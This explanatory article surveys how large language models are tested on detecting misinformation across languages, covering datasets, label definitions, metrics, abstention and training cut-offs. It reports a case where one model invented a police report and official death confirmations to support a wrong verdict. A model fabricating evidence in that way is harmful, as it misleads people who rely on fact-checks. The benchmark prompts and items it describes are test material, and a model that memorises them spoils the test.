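# Misinformation Detection with Large Language Models across Languages and Domains: Public Health, Society and Politics

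## What the models are asked to do and how they are scored

Misinformation detection is the task of deciding whether a claim is false or misleading. Professional fact-checkers do this by hand. They trace a claim to its origin, look for evidence and publish a fact-check, which gives a verdict and the reasons for it. Researchers have tried to automate this work since at least 2011. They now usually use a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on large amounts of text that answers questions asked in ordinary language. The public also uses LLMs to check claims. *Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) notes that "Hey @Grok, is this true?" has become a common query on the platform X, where Grok is the built-in chatbot.

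A model's accuracy depends on the claim's language and subject, and the size of the difference depends on how researchers measure it. English and Chinese test sets come from different fact-checking organisations and platforms, and their creators do not always define "rumour" the same way. A model can therefore score lower in Chinese for reasons unrelated to how well it understands the language.

Before LLMs, researchers detected misinformation with classifiers trained on labelled posts. The early ones relied on hand-picked features, such as a tweet's length, its negative tone or its author's profile. *Detecting Rumors from Microblogs with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2016) replaced these with a network that learns its own features from the posts about an event as they arrive. *Detect Rumors in Microblog Posts Using Propagation Structure via Kernel Learning* (Ma, Gao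 and Wong, 2017) compared whole trees of replies and retweets, because an early questioning reply may point to a false rumour, while the same reply much later may only mean that the rumour is still unresolved. *Rumor Detection on Twitter with Tree-structured Recursive Neural Networks* (Ma, Gao and Wong, 2018) built neural networks in the shape of those trees. *Rumour Detection via Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Tian, Zhang and Lau, 2021) fed a post and its replies to multilingual BERT, a smaller language model pretrained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. All these detectors need labelled examples, which are expensive. *Combating Misinformation in the Age of LLMs* (Chen and Shu, 2023) describes how researchers then began to prompt general models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly, relying on the knowledge and reasoning acquired in training, and how some added search engines where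 that knowledge was out of date. A prompted LLM often receives only the claim, without the reactions to it that reply-tree detectors largely rely on.

### What the labels mean

Misinformation is a false or misleading claim presented as fact, regardless of intent. *CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of about 20,000 Chinese claims, uses nearly the same definition.

The term "rumour" is more troublesome because it does not always mean a false claim. The survey *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media* (2017) defines a rumour as a claim that is unverified when posted and may later prove true, prove partly or entirely false, or stay unresolved. The survey criticises earlier work for treating rumours as false by definition. *False Rumors Detection on Sina Weibo*, which describes an early detector for the Chinese counterpart of Twitter, also defines a rumour as an unverified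 statement in circulation, so the word "false" in its title is needed. For the Twitter data in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2015), journalists followed events in real time and marked the tweet that confirmed or refuted each rumour.

The most widely used Weibo dataset has 2,313 "rumours", which are posts that Weibo's own complaints centre has ruled false, and 2,351 other posts. When users report a post, nine randomly selected members of a user committee examine it (Zeng, Burgess and Bruns, *Is citizen journalism better than professional journalism for fact-checking rumours in China?*, 2019). Weibo can also bypass the committee if it considers the post "obviously false", a phrase its rules don't define. Chinese law makes platforms liable for the rumours they carry, which gives Weibo a reason to rule strictly. Zeng and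 colleagues also point to cases in which state media or government bodies wrongly debunked citizens' reports to cover up a scandal or understate a death toll. The labels record the platform's rulings, so a model's answer can differ from a label without being wrong, although this evidence doesn't show that many of the 2,313 labels are wrong.

Twitter15 and Twitter16, two standard English datasets, have four classes: non-rumour, false rumour, true rumour and unverified rumour. In 2017 Ma and colleagues first labelled the events behind the tweets, using the verdicts of debunking websites such as Snopes, and then labelled the tweets themselves. They labelled a tweet about a false rumour "false" if it supported the rumour and "true" if it denied it. Similarly, they labelled tweets that denied true rumours "false". The "true rumour" class can therefore hold both tweets that spread a correct story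 and tweets that rejected an incorrect one. *Jointly embedding the local and global relations of heterogeneous graph* (2019), which uses the same data, describes the class as if it held only tweets that rejected an incorrect story.

Later researchers reduced the four classes to two, but in incompatible ways. Tian and colleagues kept only false rumours and non-rumours, to match the Weibo dataset. *Evaluating BERT-based Pre-training Language Models for Detecting Misinformation* (2022) uses two versions of each dataset, one that distinguishes all rumours from non-rumours and one that distinguishes true rumours from false ones.

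| Version of the data | Classes and number of tweets | Accuracy of always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, Twitter15 | 374 non-rumours, 370 false, 372 true, 374 unverified | 25% |
| Tian and colleagues, Twitter15 and Twitter16 combined | 575 false rumours, 579 non-rumours | 50% |
| *Evaluating BERT-based Pre-training Language Models for Detecting Misinformation*, Twitter15, rumour or not | 1,118 rumours, 372 non-rumours | 75% |
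| *Evaluating BERT-based Pre-training Language Models for Detecting Misinformation*, Twitter15, true or false | 375 true rumours, 370 false rumours | 50% |

An accuracy of 75% would be a fair result on the true-or-false version but no achievement on the rumour-or-not version, even though both use tweets from the same collection.

### One claim, from source to score

In August 2024 a story circulated in China that a butcher in Jilin Province had killed 12 people over a land dispute. The China Internet Joint Rumour Debunking Platform, a Chinese fact-checking website, reported that police had investigated and found that internet users had made up the story to attract traffic. Guo and colleagues added the claim to CANDY, stored the police finding as "gold evidence" and labelled the claim 1 for misinformation, where a true claim gets 0.

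The prompt tells the model to act as a very strict fact-checking expert and gives it the claim and its publication date. The model must give five factual statements and then a conclusion, which can only be "rumour" or "non-rumour". "Rumour" here means something false, as it does on Weibo. Asking for the reasoning first is chain-of-thought prompting. The prompt is also few-shot, because two solved examples come before the claim. One is the false claim that food with bamboo charcoal detoxifies the body, and the other is the true claim that an injured worker without a signed contract can still apply for recognition of a work injury. The prompt does not include the gold evidence.

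Baichuan4-Turbo, a Chinese model from 2024, answered "non-rumour". Its supporting statements included a police report on the suspect's motive and official confirmation of the 12 deaths, neither of which existed. Human annotators classified the explanation as "factual fabrication". In accuracy and F1, however, this counts as one error, a false claim labelled true, and has no more weight than a tentative wrong guess.

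The verdict was easy to reduce to one digit here because the story was entirely made up. Many fact-checks end in a rating such as "partially true", "misleading" or "lacks context", and fact-checking organisations use these ratings inconsistently. Qazi and colleagues therefore kept only claims with an unambiguous rating. They collected 302,288 claims through Google's index of fact-checks and removed 60,741 duplicates. Filtering by rating then removed roughly four in ten of the remaining claims, leaving 137,393. Of these, 91% were false, so the researchers sampled true claims more heavily to get a usable test set of 5,000. Because the test set contains only clear cases, the scores are a poor guide to how well models judge half-truths.

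CANDY's prompt requires the model to choose between two words. Qazi and colleagues mostly asked plain questions such as "Is this true?" in the language of the claim and let the models answer freely. Two annotators then read each answer, in machine translation where necessary, and coded it as True, False or Other. They coded any hedged answer, even "likely true", as Other. When asked whether the American politician Adam Schiff had been arrested, Llama-2-70B (2023) replied that it was not aware of any credible sources for this and advised caution. The annotators coded this reply as Other, although many readers would take it as a no. This strict rule counts many answers that lean in the right direction as abstentions, that is, responses without a clear verdict. The annotators mostly agreed, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give).

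### Evidence and dates

Both of these are closed-input tests, in which the model sees the claim but no outside evidence. To reach a correct verdict, it has to rely on what it retained from training or on cues in the claim itself. The alternative is retrieval, in which the system finds documents, by web search or in a database, and gives them to the model before it answers. The two set-ups measure different abilities. Baichuan4-Turbo was tested without retrieval and had no access to the police statement about Jilin, whereas with retrieval the main difficulty might have been finding the right page.

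The date of a claim matters for a similar reason. A model's training cut-off is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Baichuan4-Turbo's cut-off is April 2024, four months before the Jilin story, so its training data are very unlikely to include the story or its debunking. Older claims carry a risk of contamination, which means that the training data include the test claims or fact-checks about them. The model may then only be repeating a published verdict.

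Guo and colleagues therefore split their claims at each model's own cut-off. GPT-4o (2024) averaged 86.2% accuracy on claims from before the cut-off and 76.2% on later ones. Contamination probably explains only part of this ten-point drop. A model's training data also contains less background on recent events, even if it contains no fact-checks of older ones, and the two groups contain different claims. The split also varies between models because their cut-offs differ. Qazi and colleagues avoided this last problem by giving every model the same 2,112 claims from after November 2023, later than any of the cut-offs, and comparing the results with claims from before September 2021. Accuracy on definite verdicts was again lower on the later claims, though the paper describes performance on the two sets as generally comparable.

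### Scores when every claim gets a verdict

Take false claims as the thing to detect. Every verdict then falls into one of four groups:

- TP, true positives: false claims that the model calls false
- FN, false negatives: false claims that the model calls true
- FP, false positives: true claims that the model calls false, or false alarms
- TN, true negatives: true claims that the model calls true

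Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. Precision is the share of "false" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of false claims that the model labels "false".

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN} \qquad \text{Precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either of them is low:

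$$F1_{\text{false}} = \frac{2 \times \text{Precision} \times \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision}+\text{Recall}} = \frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}$$

TN does not appear in this formula, so a model gets no credit in F1 for the true claims it recognises. Exchanging the roles of the two classes gives an F1 for true claims, and macro-F1 is the average of the two, so that the rarer class counts as much as the commoner one:

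$$F1_{\text{true}} = \frac{2TN}{2TN+FP+FN} \qquad \text{Macro-F1} = \frac{F1_{\text{false}}+F1_{\text{true}}}{2}$$

AUROC needs more than a verdict. The model has to give each claim a score, for instance the probability it assigns to the answer "true". AUROC is the probability that a random true claim gets a higher score than a random false one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{true}} > s_{\text{false}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{true}} = s_{\text{false}})$$

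Suppose a model gives two true claims scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two false claims scores of 0.7 and 0.2. Of the four pairs of a true and a false claim, three are in the right order (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), so AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Since only the order matters, a model that gives every claim a high score can have a good AUROC but low accuracy, because it labels nearly all of them "true".

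### Worked example: the culture claims in CANDY

Accuracy and F1 can differ widely. CANDY has 1,569 claims about culture, 323 false and 1,246 true. On these, Guo and colleagues report an accuracy of 82.75% and an F1 of 27.57% for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. These percentages and the class totals are enough to calculate roughly how many true and false claims the model classified correctly.

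Accuracy gives the number of errors:

$$FP+FN = (1-0.8275) \times 1569 \approx 271$$

If the F1 refers to the false claims, then

$$0.2757 = \frac{2TP}{2TP+271} \quad\Rightarrow\quad 2TP = \frac{0.2757 \times 271}{1-0.2757} \approx 103 \quad\Rightarrow\quad TP \approx 52$$

$$FN \approx 323-52 = 271 \qquad FP \approx 271-271 = 0$$

The model caught about 52 of the 323 false claims and flagged almost no true ones, so its recall was about 16% and its precision close to 100%. These counts are approximate, partly because the published figures are averages over three prompts. A program that labelled every claim true would be right on 1,246 of 1,569 claims, or 79.4%, about three points below the model's accuracy. The model's macro-F1 is roughly 59%, raised by an F1 of about 90% for true claims.

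Guo and colleagues do not say which F1 they report, but only the F1 for false claims can be as low as 27.57%. Although they mention a "micro average", micro-averaging over the two classes would make F1 equal to accuracy, and the reported F1 is 55 points lower. There are only 323 false claims, so at least 975 of the 1,298 correct verdicts must be on true claims. The F1 for true claims is therefore at least 88%, which makes macro-F1 at least 44%.

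This reading conflicts with the text of *CANDY*, which attributes the low F1 of small models to labeling most claims as misinformation. The published numbers for the culture claims imply that Qwen-2.5-7B labeled nearly everything as true, so anyone relying on it there would be more likely to miss misinformation than to see true claims flagged as false.

### Scores when the model may abstain

A model that can decline to answer needs other measures. Let C be the number of correct definite verdicts, W the number of wrong ones and A the number of abstentions. Qazi and colleagues use three:

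$$\text{Selective accuracy} = \frac{C}{C+W} \qquad \text{Certainty rate} = \frac{C+W}{C+W+A}$$

$$\text{Abstention-friendly accuracy} = \frac{C+A}{C+W+A}$$

Selective accuracy is the share of definite verdicts that are correct. The certainty rate is the share of claims that get a definite verdict. Abstention-friendly accuracy is the share of claims that the model either answers correctly or does not answer. The argument for this measure is that in medicine or law a confident error does more harm than no answer.

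The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview (2024) could be reported as 84%, about 88% or about 60%, depending on how abstentions are counted. The model gave a verdict on 72% of claims (its certainty rate), and 84% of those verdicts were right (its selective accuracy). Per 1,000 claims, that is 720 verdicts, about 605 of them right and 115 wrong, and 280 abstentions. Counting abstentions as correct gives an abstention-friendly accuracy of about 88%, while counting them as failures gives about 60%.

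Each measure is also easy to inflate. A model that never gives a definite verdict has an abstention-friendly accuracy of 100%, and one that answers only the easiest claims can have a high selective accuracy. This affects comparisons between models in practice. When asked "Is this true?", GPT-4 (2023) gave a definite verdict on 1,494 of the 5,000 claims and Llama-2-7B (2023) on 3,190, so their selective accuracies describe different sets of claims. Qazi and colleagues repeated the comparison on claims where every model had given a verdict, but only 357 were left for this question. Comparisons between languages have the same problem. If a model abstains more often in Hindi than in English, its selective accuracy in Hindi is based on fewer and perhaps easier claims, and the gap between the two languages can look narrower than it is.

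## Tests on claims collected separately in each language

The most direct way to compare languages is to collect claims that fact-checkers in each country have judged and give them all to the same model. The claims in each language come from its own politicians, newspapers and social media. This design is realistic, because a Hindi speaker mostly wants to check rumours that circulate in Hindi. But it isolates the effect of language poorly, because the claims also differ between languages.

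### How FactSpan was built

FactSpan is a set of 61,514 claims in 30 languages, dating from 2007 to 2024. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, assembled it from two sources and tested five models on it. The claims up to 2020 come from X-Fact, an older multilingual dataset. The later ones come from a public feed of ClaimReview tags, which fact-checkers add to their articles so that search engines can find them. The researchers kept later claims only if they came from organisations that the International Fact-Checking Network or the Duke Reporters' Lab recognises. They then used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to remove claims that were cut off mid-sentence or made no sense without a picture or video.

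The number of claims varies widely by language. English has 23,215 (38% of the total), Portuguese 8,371 and Khmer 118. Chinese has only 280, which the paper describes as Taiwanese Mandarin. With 280 claims, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, and more if the model abstains often. Claims checked in Taiwan may also differ a lot from those checked in mainland China. FactSpan is therefore of little use for comparing English with Chinese.

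Unlike Qazi and colleagues, Saju and colleagues kept claims with intermediate ratings. They counted "mostly true" as true, and "mostly false" and "partly false or misleading" as false. The correct answer to a half-truth is therefore "false", which a careful reader might dispute.

In this closed-input test, the models received an English prompt with a numbered batch of claims and were asked to label each one "true", "false" or "no verdict", without an explanation.

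### Accuracy and abstention in FactSpan

GPT-4o (2024) had the highest accuracy, 73.31%, and also the highest share of claims without a verdict, 43.02%. The accuracy must exclude claims on which the model abstained, because the two figures add up to more than 100%. A follow-up test on newer claims confirms this, since GPT-4o gave a verdict on 917 of 1,970 claims and its reported accuracy of 83.5332% equals 766 out of 917.

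Multiplying accuracy by the share of claims that received a verdict gives the correct verdicts as a share of all claims:

$$\text{GPT-4o: } 0.7331 \times (1-0.4302) \approx 0.418 \qquad \text{LLaMA 3.1 8B: } 0.6382 \times (1-0.1036) \approx 0.572$$

The same calculation works for all five models:

| Model | Accuracy when it gave a verdict | No verdict | Correct verdicts, share of all claims | Wrong verdicts, share of all claims |
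|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 73.3% | 43.0% | 41.8% | 15.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024 version) | 69.4% | 16.6% | 57.9% | 25.5% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B (2024) | 63.8% | 10.4% | 57.2% | 32.4% |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B (2024) | 54.6% | 25.6% | 40.6% | 33.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B (2023) | 53.4% | 36.7% | 33.8% | 29.5% |

GPT-4o drops from first place to third, 15 points behind LLaMA 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. (The paper's introduction gives LLaMA 3.1 8B an accuracy of 62.73% instead of 63.82%, which would not change the order.)

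Per 100 claims, GPT-3.5 gave about 16 more correct verdicts than GPT-4o, but also about 10 more wrong ones. GPT-4o is therefore preferable if a wrong verdict does at least 1.6 times as much harm as a correct one does good. That seems likely for a platform that attaches public labels to posts, but is less clear for a fact-checker who wants a first guess and will check the claim anyway.

Surprisingly, LLaMA 3.1 8B beat the 70B version, which has almost nine times as many parameters. This may be partly because the researchers ran the 8B model on their own server and the 70B model through a commercial service. The set-up affected the 8B model's results when they later ran it both ways on newer claims. The local copy abstained far less often and was slightly less accurate.

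### GPT-3.5's errors by language and topic

Saju and colleagues analysed GPT-3.5's errors in most detail. Its error rate was 49.9% in Serbian, 46% in Arabic and 41.9% in Polish, but only 17.1% in German and 12.5% in Dutch. By topic, the error rate was highest for economy and environment, at 37.1%, and was 21.9% for health and pandemics. The other three topics were politics and governance, society and culture, and conflict and security.

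GPT-3.5's error rate varied more when claims were grouped by language, date, type and topic together than by one of these alone. On Serbian claims from before 2019 that stated a fact about the economy or environment, it was wrong 67.6% of the time. On German claims from after 2019 that expressed an opinion about health, it was wrong 5.2% of the time.

Two claims from the dataset show how much the material varies. One, in Serbian, is that Serbia's agricultural exports in early 2011 were 40% higher than a year before. Fact-checkers rated it true, but GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 3.1 8B labelled it false, and GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.1 70B gave no verdict. Only Mixtral, the least accurate model overall, labelled it correctly. The other, in German, is that the coronavirus contains parts of HIV and was therefore made in a laboratory. All five models correctly labelled it false. Perfect Serbian would not help a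 model whose training data lacked the export figures, whereas the HIV story circulated in many languages in 2020.

Because these attributes overlap, Saju and colleagues also ran a logistic regression, which estimates each attribute's effect with the others held constant. It expresses effects as odds ratios. The odds are the number of correct verdicts per wrong one, and an odds ratio below 1 means correct verdicts become less likely.

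| Attribute of the claim | Odds ratio for a correct verdict by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|
| Arabic instead of English | 0.43 |
| Italian instead of English | 0.50 |
| Polish instead of English | 0.58 |
| Partly true or misleading instead of false | 0.50 |
| Opinion instead of fact | 2.70 |
| Each later year | 1.098 |

Suppose the model is right on 75% of some group of English claims, which is odds of 3 to 1. For comparable Arabic claims, the odds would be 3 × 0.43, or 1.29 to 1, which is an accuracy of 56%. The effect of language is therefore still large after these adjustments. But the regression can only adjust for attributes that the researchers recorded, and they did not record how widely a story had been reported. Serbian had the highest raw error rate, but the paper does not single it out when reporting the regression results. This may mean that many of the Serbian errors came from the kind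 of claim rather than the language.

A common explanation for weak results in a language is a shortage of training text. To examine this, the researchers used a classification by Joshi and colleagues (2020), which sorts languages by their digital resources:

- Class 0: exceptionally limited resources
- Class 1: some unlabelled text but very few labelled datasets
- Class 2: a small set of labelled datasets
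- Class 3: a strong presence on the web
- Class 4: plenty of unlabelled text but fewer labelled datasets
- Class 5: plenty of both

The highest and lowest error rates in FactSpan do not fit this order well. Arabic is in class 5, with English and German, yet GPT-3.5 was wrong on nearly half of the Arabic claims. Dutch, in class 4, had the lowest error rate. Resources may still matter for the languages in the lowest classes, but they can't explain why GPT-3.5 did so much worse on Arabic than on Dutch.

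### Facts and opinions

The paper's title refers to a gap found in all five models, which were less accurate on claims stated as facts than on claims expressed as opinions. The gap ranged from 10 points (LLaMA 3.1 8B) to 19 points (GPT-3.5). GPT-4o scored 64.83% on facts and 78.79% on opinions. The other recorded attributes don't explain the gap. For GPT-3.5, the odds ratio is about 2.4 in the raw scores and 2.70 in the regression, which accounts for those attributes.

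Saju and colleagues suggest that the models judge claims by tone, formality and plausibility, which works better for opinions than for specific facts. This explanation is plausible, but the categories are loose. GPT-3.5 sorted the claims, and it classified the HIV story as an opinion, although the story reads like a statement of fact. It did the same with an Italian headline about how much Italy and Europe spend on immigration. That headline states nothing that could be true or false, and none of the models gave a verdict on it. The researchers checked 50 of the classifications by hand and agreed with 48. Still, the "opinion" class appears to contain a good number of sweeping political stories and familiar hoaxes, so some of the gap between opinions and specific facts may be a gap between those stories and obscure statistics.

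### Verdicts by language and region

Qazi and colleagues tested nine models on 5,000 claims, in 47 languages, that 174 fact-checking organisations had judged. The models were Llama-2 in three sizes (2023), Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B (2023), and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1-preview. The researchers compared only the four languages with the most claims, none of which is Chinese. They left o1-preview out of this comparison and averaged the results over three plain questions asked in the language of the claim.

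Accuracy on definite verdicts was lower in Portuguese and Hindi than in English, by at most 4.3%. That is a small difference compared with FactSpan's. The differences in how often the models gave a verdict at all are much larger. The paper lists the number of definite verdicts per model and language, from which the certainty rates follow:

| Language | Claims | All eight models | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
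|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,769 | 67% | 48% | 57% | 79% | 72% |
| Portuguese | 734 | 58% | 27% | 41% | 82% | 59% |
| Spanish | 525 | 46% | 22% | 32% | 68% | 49% |
| Hindi | 399 | 30% | 19% | 30% | 45% | 21% |

Even if the models' definite verdicts were equally accurate in both languages, a Hindi claim would get a correct verdict less than half as often as an English one. Comparing only selective accuracy misses nearly all of this gap.

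Qazi and colleagues regard the lower certainty in languages other than English as useful caution, but this is only partly convincing. Their category "Other" includes nonsensical and irrelevant replies as well as hedged ones, so a low certainty rate can also mean the model failed to produce a usable answer. The annotators also read the non-English replies in machine translation, which may have made some firm verdicts look vague.

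The researchers also compared the models' accuracy by region. Two annotators assigned each claim to the Global North (roughly, the richer countries) or the Global South, or set it aside if it belonged to neither. The test used 1,000 claims from each region, half true and half false. When they gave definite verdicts, five models (Llama-2 in all three sizes, Mixtral-8x7B and o1-preview) were less accurate on Southern claims, by 6.2% to 12.1%. GPT-4o's drop of 3.9% was not statistically significant, but the test could easily have missed a real difference because GPT-4o gave a verdict on only 224 Southern claims, compared with 509 Northern ones. Llama-2-7B gave verdicts on 872 Southern and 958 Northern claims, and Mistral-7B hardly differed between the regions.

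This comparison is better controlled than the one by language because both regions start with the same share of false claims. However, the models abstained more often on false claims than on true ones, so the claims they did answer may not be half true and half false. A claim's region also does not determine its language. A model may understand an English claim about South African infrastructure but lack the facts to check it. The results suggest that missing knowledge about a place is part of the problem, though the test does not separate this from the effect of the claims' language.

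### Are small models confident and large ones cautious?

The best-known finding of Qazi and colleagues is that small models were more confident than large ones but less accurate. GPT-4o reached a selective accuracy of up to 89% but gave a definite verdict on fewer than 40% of difficult claims. Llama-2-7B gave a definite verdict on up to 88% of claims, with an accuracy of about 60%. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which less competent people tend to overestimate themselves. This is a practical concern for organisations with little money because they tend to use small models, which are the most often confidently wrong.

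"Confidence" here means only that a reply contains a definite verdict. The pattern has exceptions within the study. The large o1-preview was both accurate and fairly decisive. Mistral-7B, one of the smallest models, gave fewer verdicts in Hindi than GPT-4o did. When asked "Is this true?", Mistral-7B gave a verdict on 45% of all claims, compared with 51% for Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model from the same company. In FactSpan, LLaMA 3.1 8B abstained less than the 70B version, which fits the pattern, but it was also more accurate.

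More recent measurements suggest that size is not the deciding factor. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* is a test of factual recall from a company that evaluates commercial models. Its hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a correct one:

$$\text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partial}+\text{not attempted}}$$

In an earlier version of the test, very small models had the lowest rates, with 1% for MiniCPM5-1B and 12% for G9v3-3B. If small models were generally overconfident, their rates should be high. The company, Artificial Analysis (2026), changed the questions in October 2026, so these figures are not directly comparable with later ones.

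The rates differ widely among the leading models of late 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

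These rates can be converted approximately into the measures used for fact-checking. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. It got about 11% of the remaining 42% wrong, which is 4.6% of all questions. So it attempted about 63% of the questions and was right on 93% of those. For Claude Opus 5.5, Artificial Analysis reports an overall score of 48, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If c is the share of correct answers, then

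$$c - 0.50\,(1-c) = 0.48 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c \approx 0.65$$

Claude Opus 5.5 attempted about 83% of the questions and was right on 79% of those, so it got about 65% of all the questions right and 17% wrong. Both are leading models, but one is much more cautious than the other. How often a model guesses seems to depend more on how its developer trained it than on its size.

The test uses factual questions instead of claims, so it doesn't measure how often these models would abstain on a rumour. But it is good evidence against treating the pattern of 2023 and 2024 as a general rule. Someone choosing a model for fact-checking in 2026 would need to measure its abstentions directly.

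### Measuring inequality between languages

*Performance unfairness of large language models in cross-language fact-checking* (2026), a study from Hong Kong Baptist University, tests models on 4,500 claims in nine languages from six language families. It scores them on four tasks: following instructions, judging whether a claim is true, producing evidence, and rating how much a claim deserves checking. It summarises the differences between languages with measures that economists use for income inequality. With many languages, these are easier to read than a list of pairwise gaps.

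For n languages with scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and an average of $\mu$, the four measures in their usual form are:

$$\text{Standard deviation: } \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2} \qquad \text{Coefficient of variation: } \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

$$\text{Gini coefficient: } \frac{\sum_i\sum_j |x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\mu} \qquad \text{Theil index: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{x_i}{\mu}\ln\frac{x_i}{\mu}$$

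All four measures are zero when every language has the same score. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 80%, 70% and 60% in three languages. The standard deviation is then 8.2 points, the coefficient of variation 0.117, the Gini coefficient 0.063 and the Theil index 0.007. These values would be small for incomes, but the size of the measured inequality depends on whether we use accuracy or error rates. With the error rates for the same results (20%, 30% and 40%), the Gini coefficient rises to 0.148, because the average is lower while the differences are unchanged.

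The study found substantial disparities between languages, with higher scores for those with rich resources. Prompting the model to keep to a specific role reduced the disparities, as did fine-tuning (training the model further on examples of the task). Fine-tuning helped more, and most consistently in rating which claims deserve checking. A lower inequality score is an improvement only if average performance doesn't fall, since a model that is equally bad in all nine languages would get zero, the best possible score. The measures also don't show whether a model does poorly in a language because of the language itself or because the claims are harder.

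### How the share of false claims changes a score

The share of false claims in a fact-checker's work depends on which claims it chooses to check. Some fact-checkers mainly check politicians' statements, many of which turn out to be true, while others mainly check viral posts, which are nearly all false. The pool from which Qazi and colleagues drew their test set had 125,215 false claims and 12,178 true ones. A program that always answers "false" would be right on 91% of that pool, but on only 59% of the final test set, where 2,967 of the 5,000 claims were false.

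A hypothetical example shows how this affects comparisons between languages. A model recognises 90% of false claims and 60% of true claims in each of two languages, so it is equally good in both. The test set for language A has 900 false and 100 true claims, and the one for language B has 500 of each.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims, correctly labelled | 810 of 900 | 450 of 500 |
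| True claims, correctly labelled | 60 of 100 | 300 of 500 |
| Accuracy | 87% | 75% |
| Macro-F1 | 70% | 74% |
| Average of the two recognition rates | 75% | 75% |

Accuracy gives language A a lead of 12 points that has nothing to do with language. Macro-F1 doesn't solve the problem either. It puts language B ahead, because the 90 false claims that the model wrongly calls true in language A swamp the 60 true claims that it gets right. Only the last row, often called balanced accuracy, shows that the model is equally good in both. If p is the share of false claims, the gap in accuracy is

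$$\text{Gap} = (p_A - p_B) \times (\text{recognition rate for false claims} - \text{recognition rate for true claims})$$

In the example this is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The gap disappears if the two languages have the same share of false claims, or if the model recognises true and false claims equally well. It reverses if the model is better at recognising true claims.

Qazi and colleagues tried to prevent this problem by sampling equal numbers of true and false claims in each language. Where a language had too few true claims, they filled its quota with false ones, so the test set has 934 more false claims than true ones and the problem remains in some of the 47 languages. They also calculated balanced accuracy as a check. Saju and colleagues did not equalise the shares, and they do not report how many claims in each language are false. The difference between Serbian and Dutch could therefore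 partly reflect what fact-checkers in each language choose to check. Half-truths also lower the score of a language whose fact-checkers often use such ratings, because they count as false in FactSpan and GPT-3.5 had only half the odds of labelling them correctly.

Even if each language had equal shares of true and false claims, the claims would still differ in difficulty, as the Serbian export figures and the HIV story do. Tests that present the same claims in every language remove this difference, but they usually have to use translated text.

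### FactSpan's higher accuracy after the cut-off

Models should do worse on claims from after their training cut-off. In FactSpan, most did better:

| Model | Training cut-off | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | 66.05% | 79.75% |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 72.57% | 80.45% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 63.33% | 68.55% |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | December 2023 | about 55% | about 55% |

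Saju and colleagues offer several explanations. OpenAI may have updated its models with newer data after the official cut-off. A claim from after the cut-off may be about an older event. The models may also judge claims by their style, which doesn't go out of date.

To test the second explanation, the researchers collected 3,033 newer claims, dated from August 2024 to February 2025, and used GPT-4o to identify those referring to events after each model's cut-off. GPT-4o abstained more often on the new set as a whole (51.6% of claims), and so did GPT-3.5 (34.7%, twice its earlier rate). But when GPT-4o gave a verdict, it was right on 83.5% of the claims about later events and 81.7% of the others, so old events in new claims don't explain its high accuracy.

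A change in the share of false claims might explain this. A model that has no information about an event but tends to answer "false" will do well if most new claims are false. FactSpan also switches from X-Fact to the ClaimReview feed after 2020, at almost the same point as GPT-3.5's cut-off. Qazi and colleagues drew their pool of claims, which were overwhelmingly false, from an index of the same kind of tags.

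If GPT-3.5 correctly classified 85% of false claims and 45% of true ones, which are invented but plausible rates, raising the share of false claims from 53% to 87% would raise its accuracy from 66% to 80%. Raising the share from 70% to 87% would produce about half of that improvement. The pattern across models also fits this explanation. GPT-3.5, which has the earliest cut-off, improved most. The other models improved less, as one would expect given that their "before" claims already include two or more years of claims from the ClaimReview feed.

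The regression is evidence that this is not the full explanation. It controls for the fact-checkers' label, and GPT-3.5's odds of a correct verdict still rose by 9.8% with each later year. If the claims after the cut-off are on average five years newer than the rest, that trend alone would raise its accuracy from 66% to about 76%. However, the trend may arise because the new source contains fewer obscure statistics and more viral hoaxes, which are easier to recognise, rather than because the model has more knowledge of recent events.

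Guo and colleagues and Qazi and colleagues both found instead that accuracy fell after the cut-off. Half of the newer claims that Qazi and colleagues used were false, compared with 57% of the older ones, so even this comparison isn't perfectly balanced. With the invented rates above, that drop in the share of false claims would alone lower accuracy by about three points.

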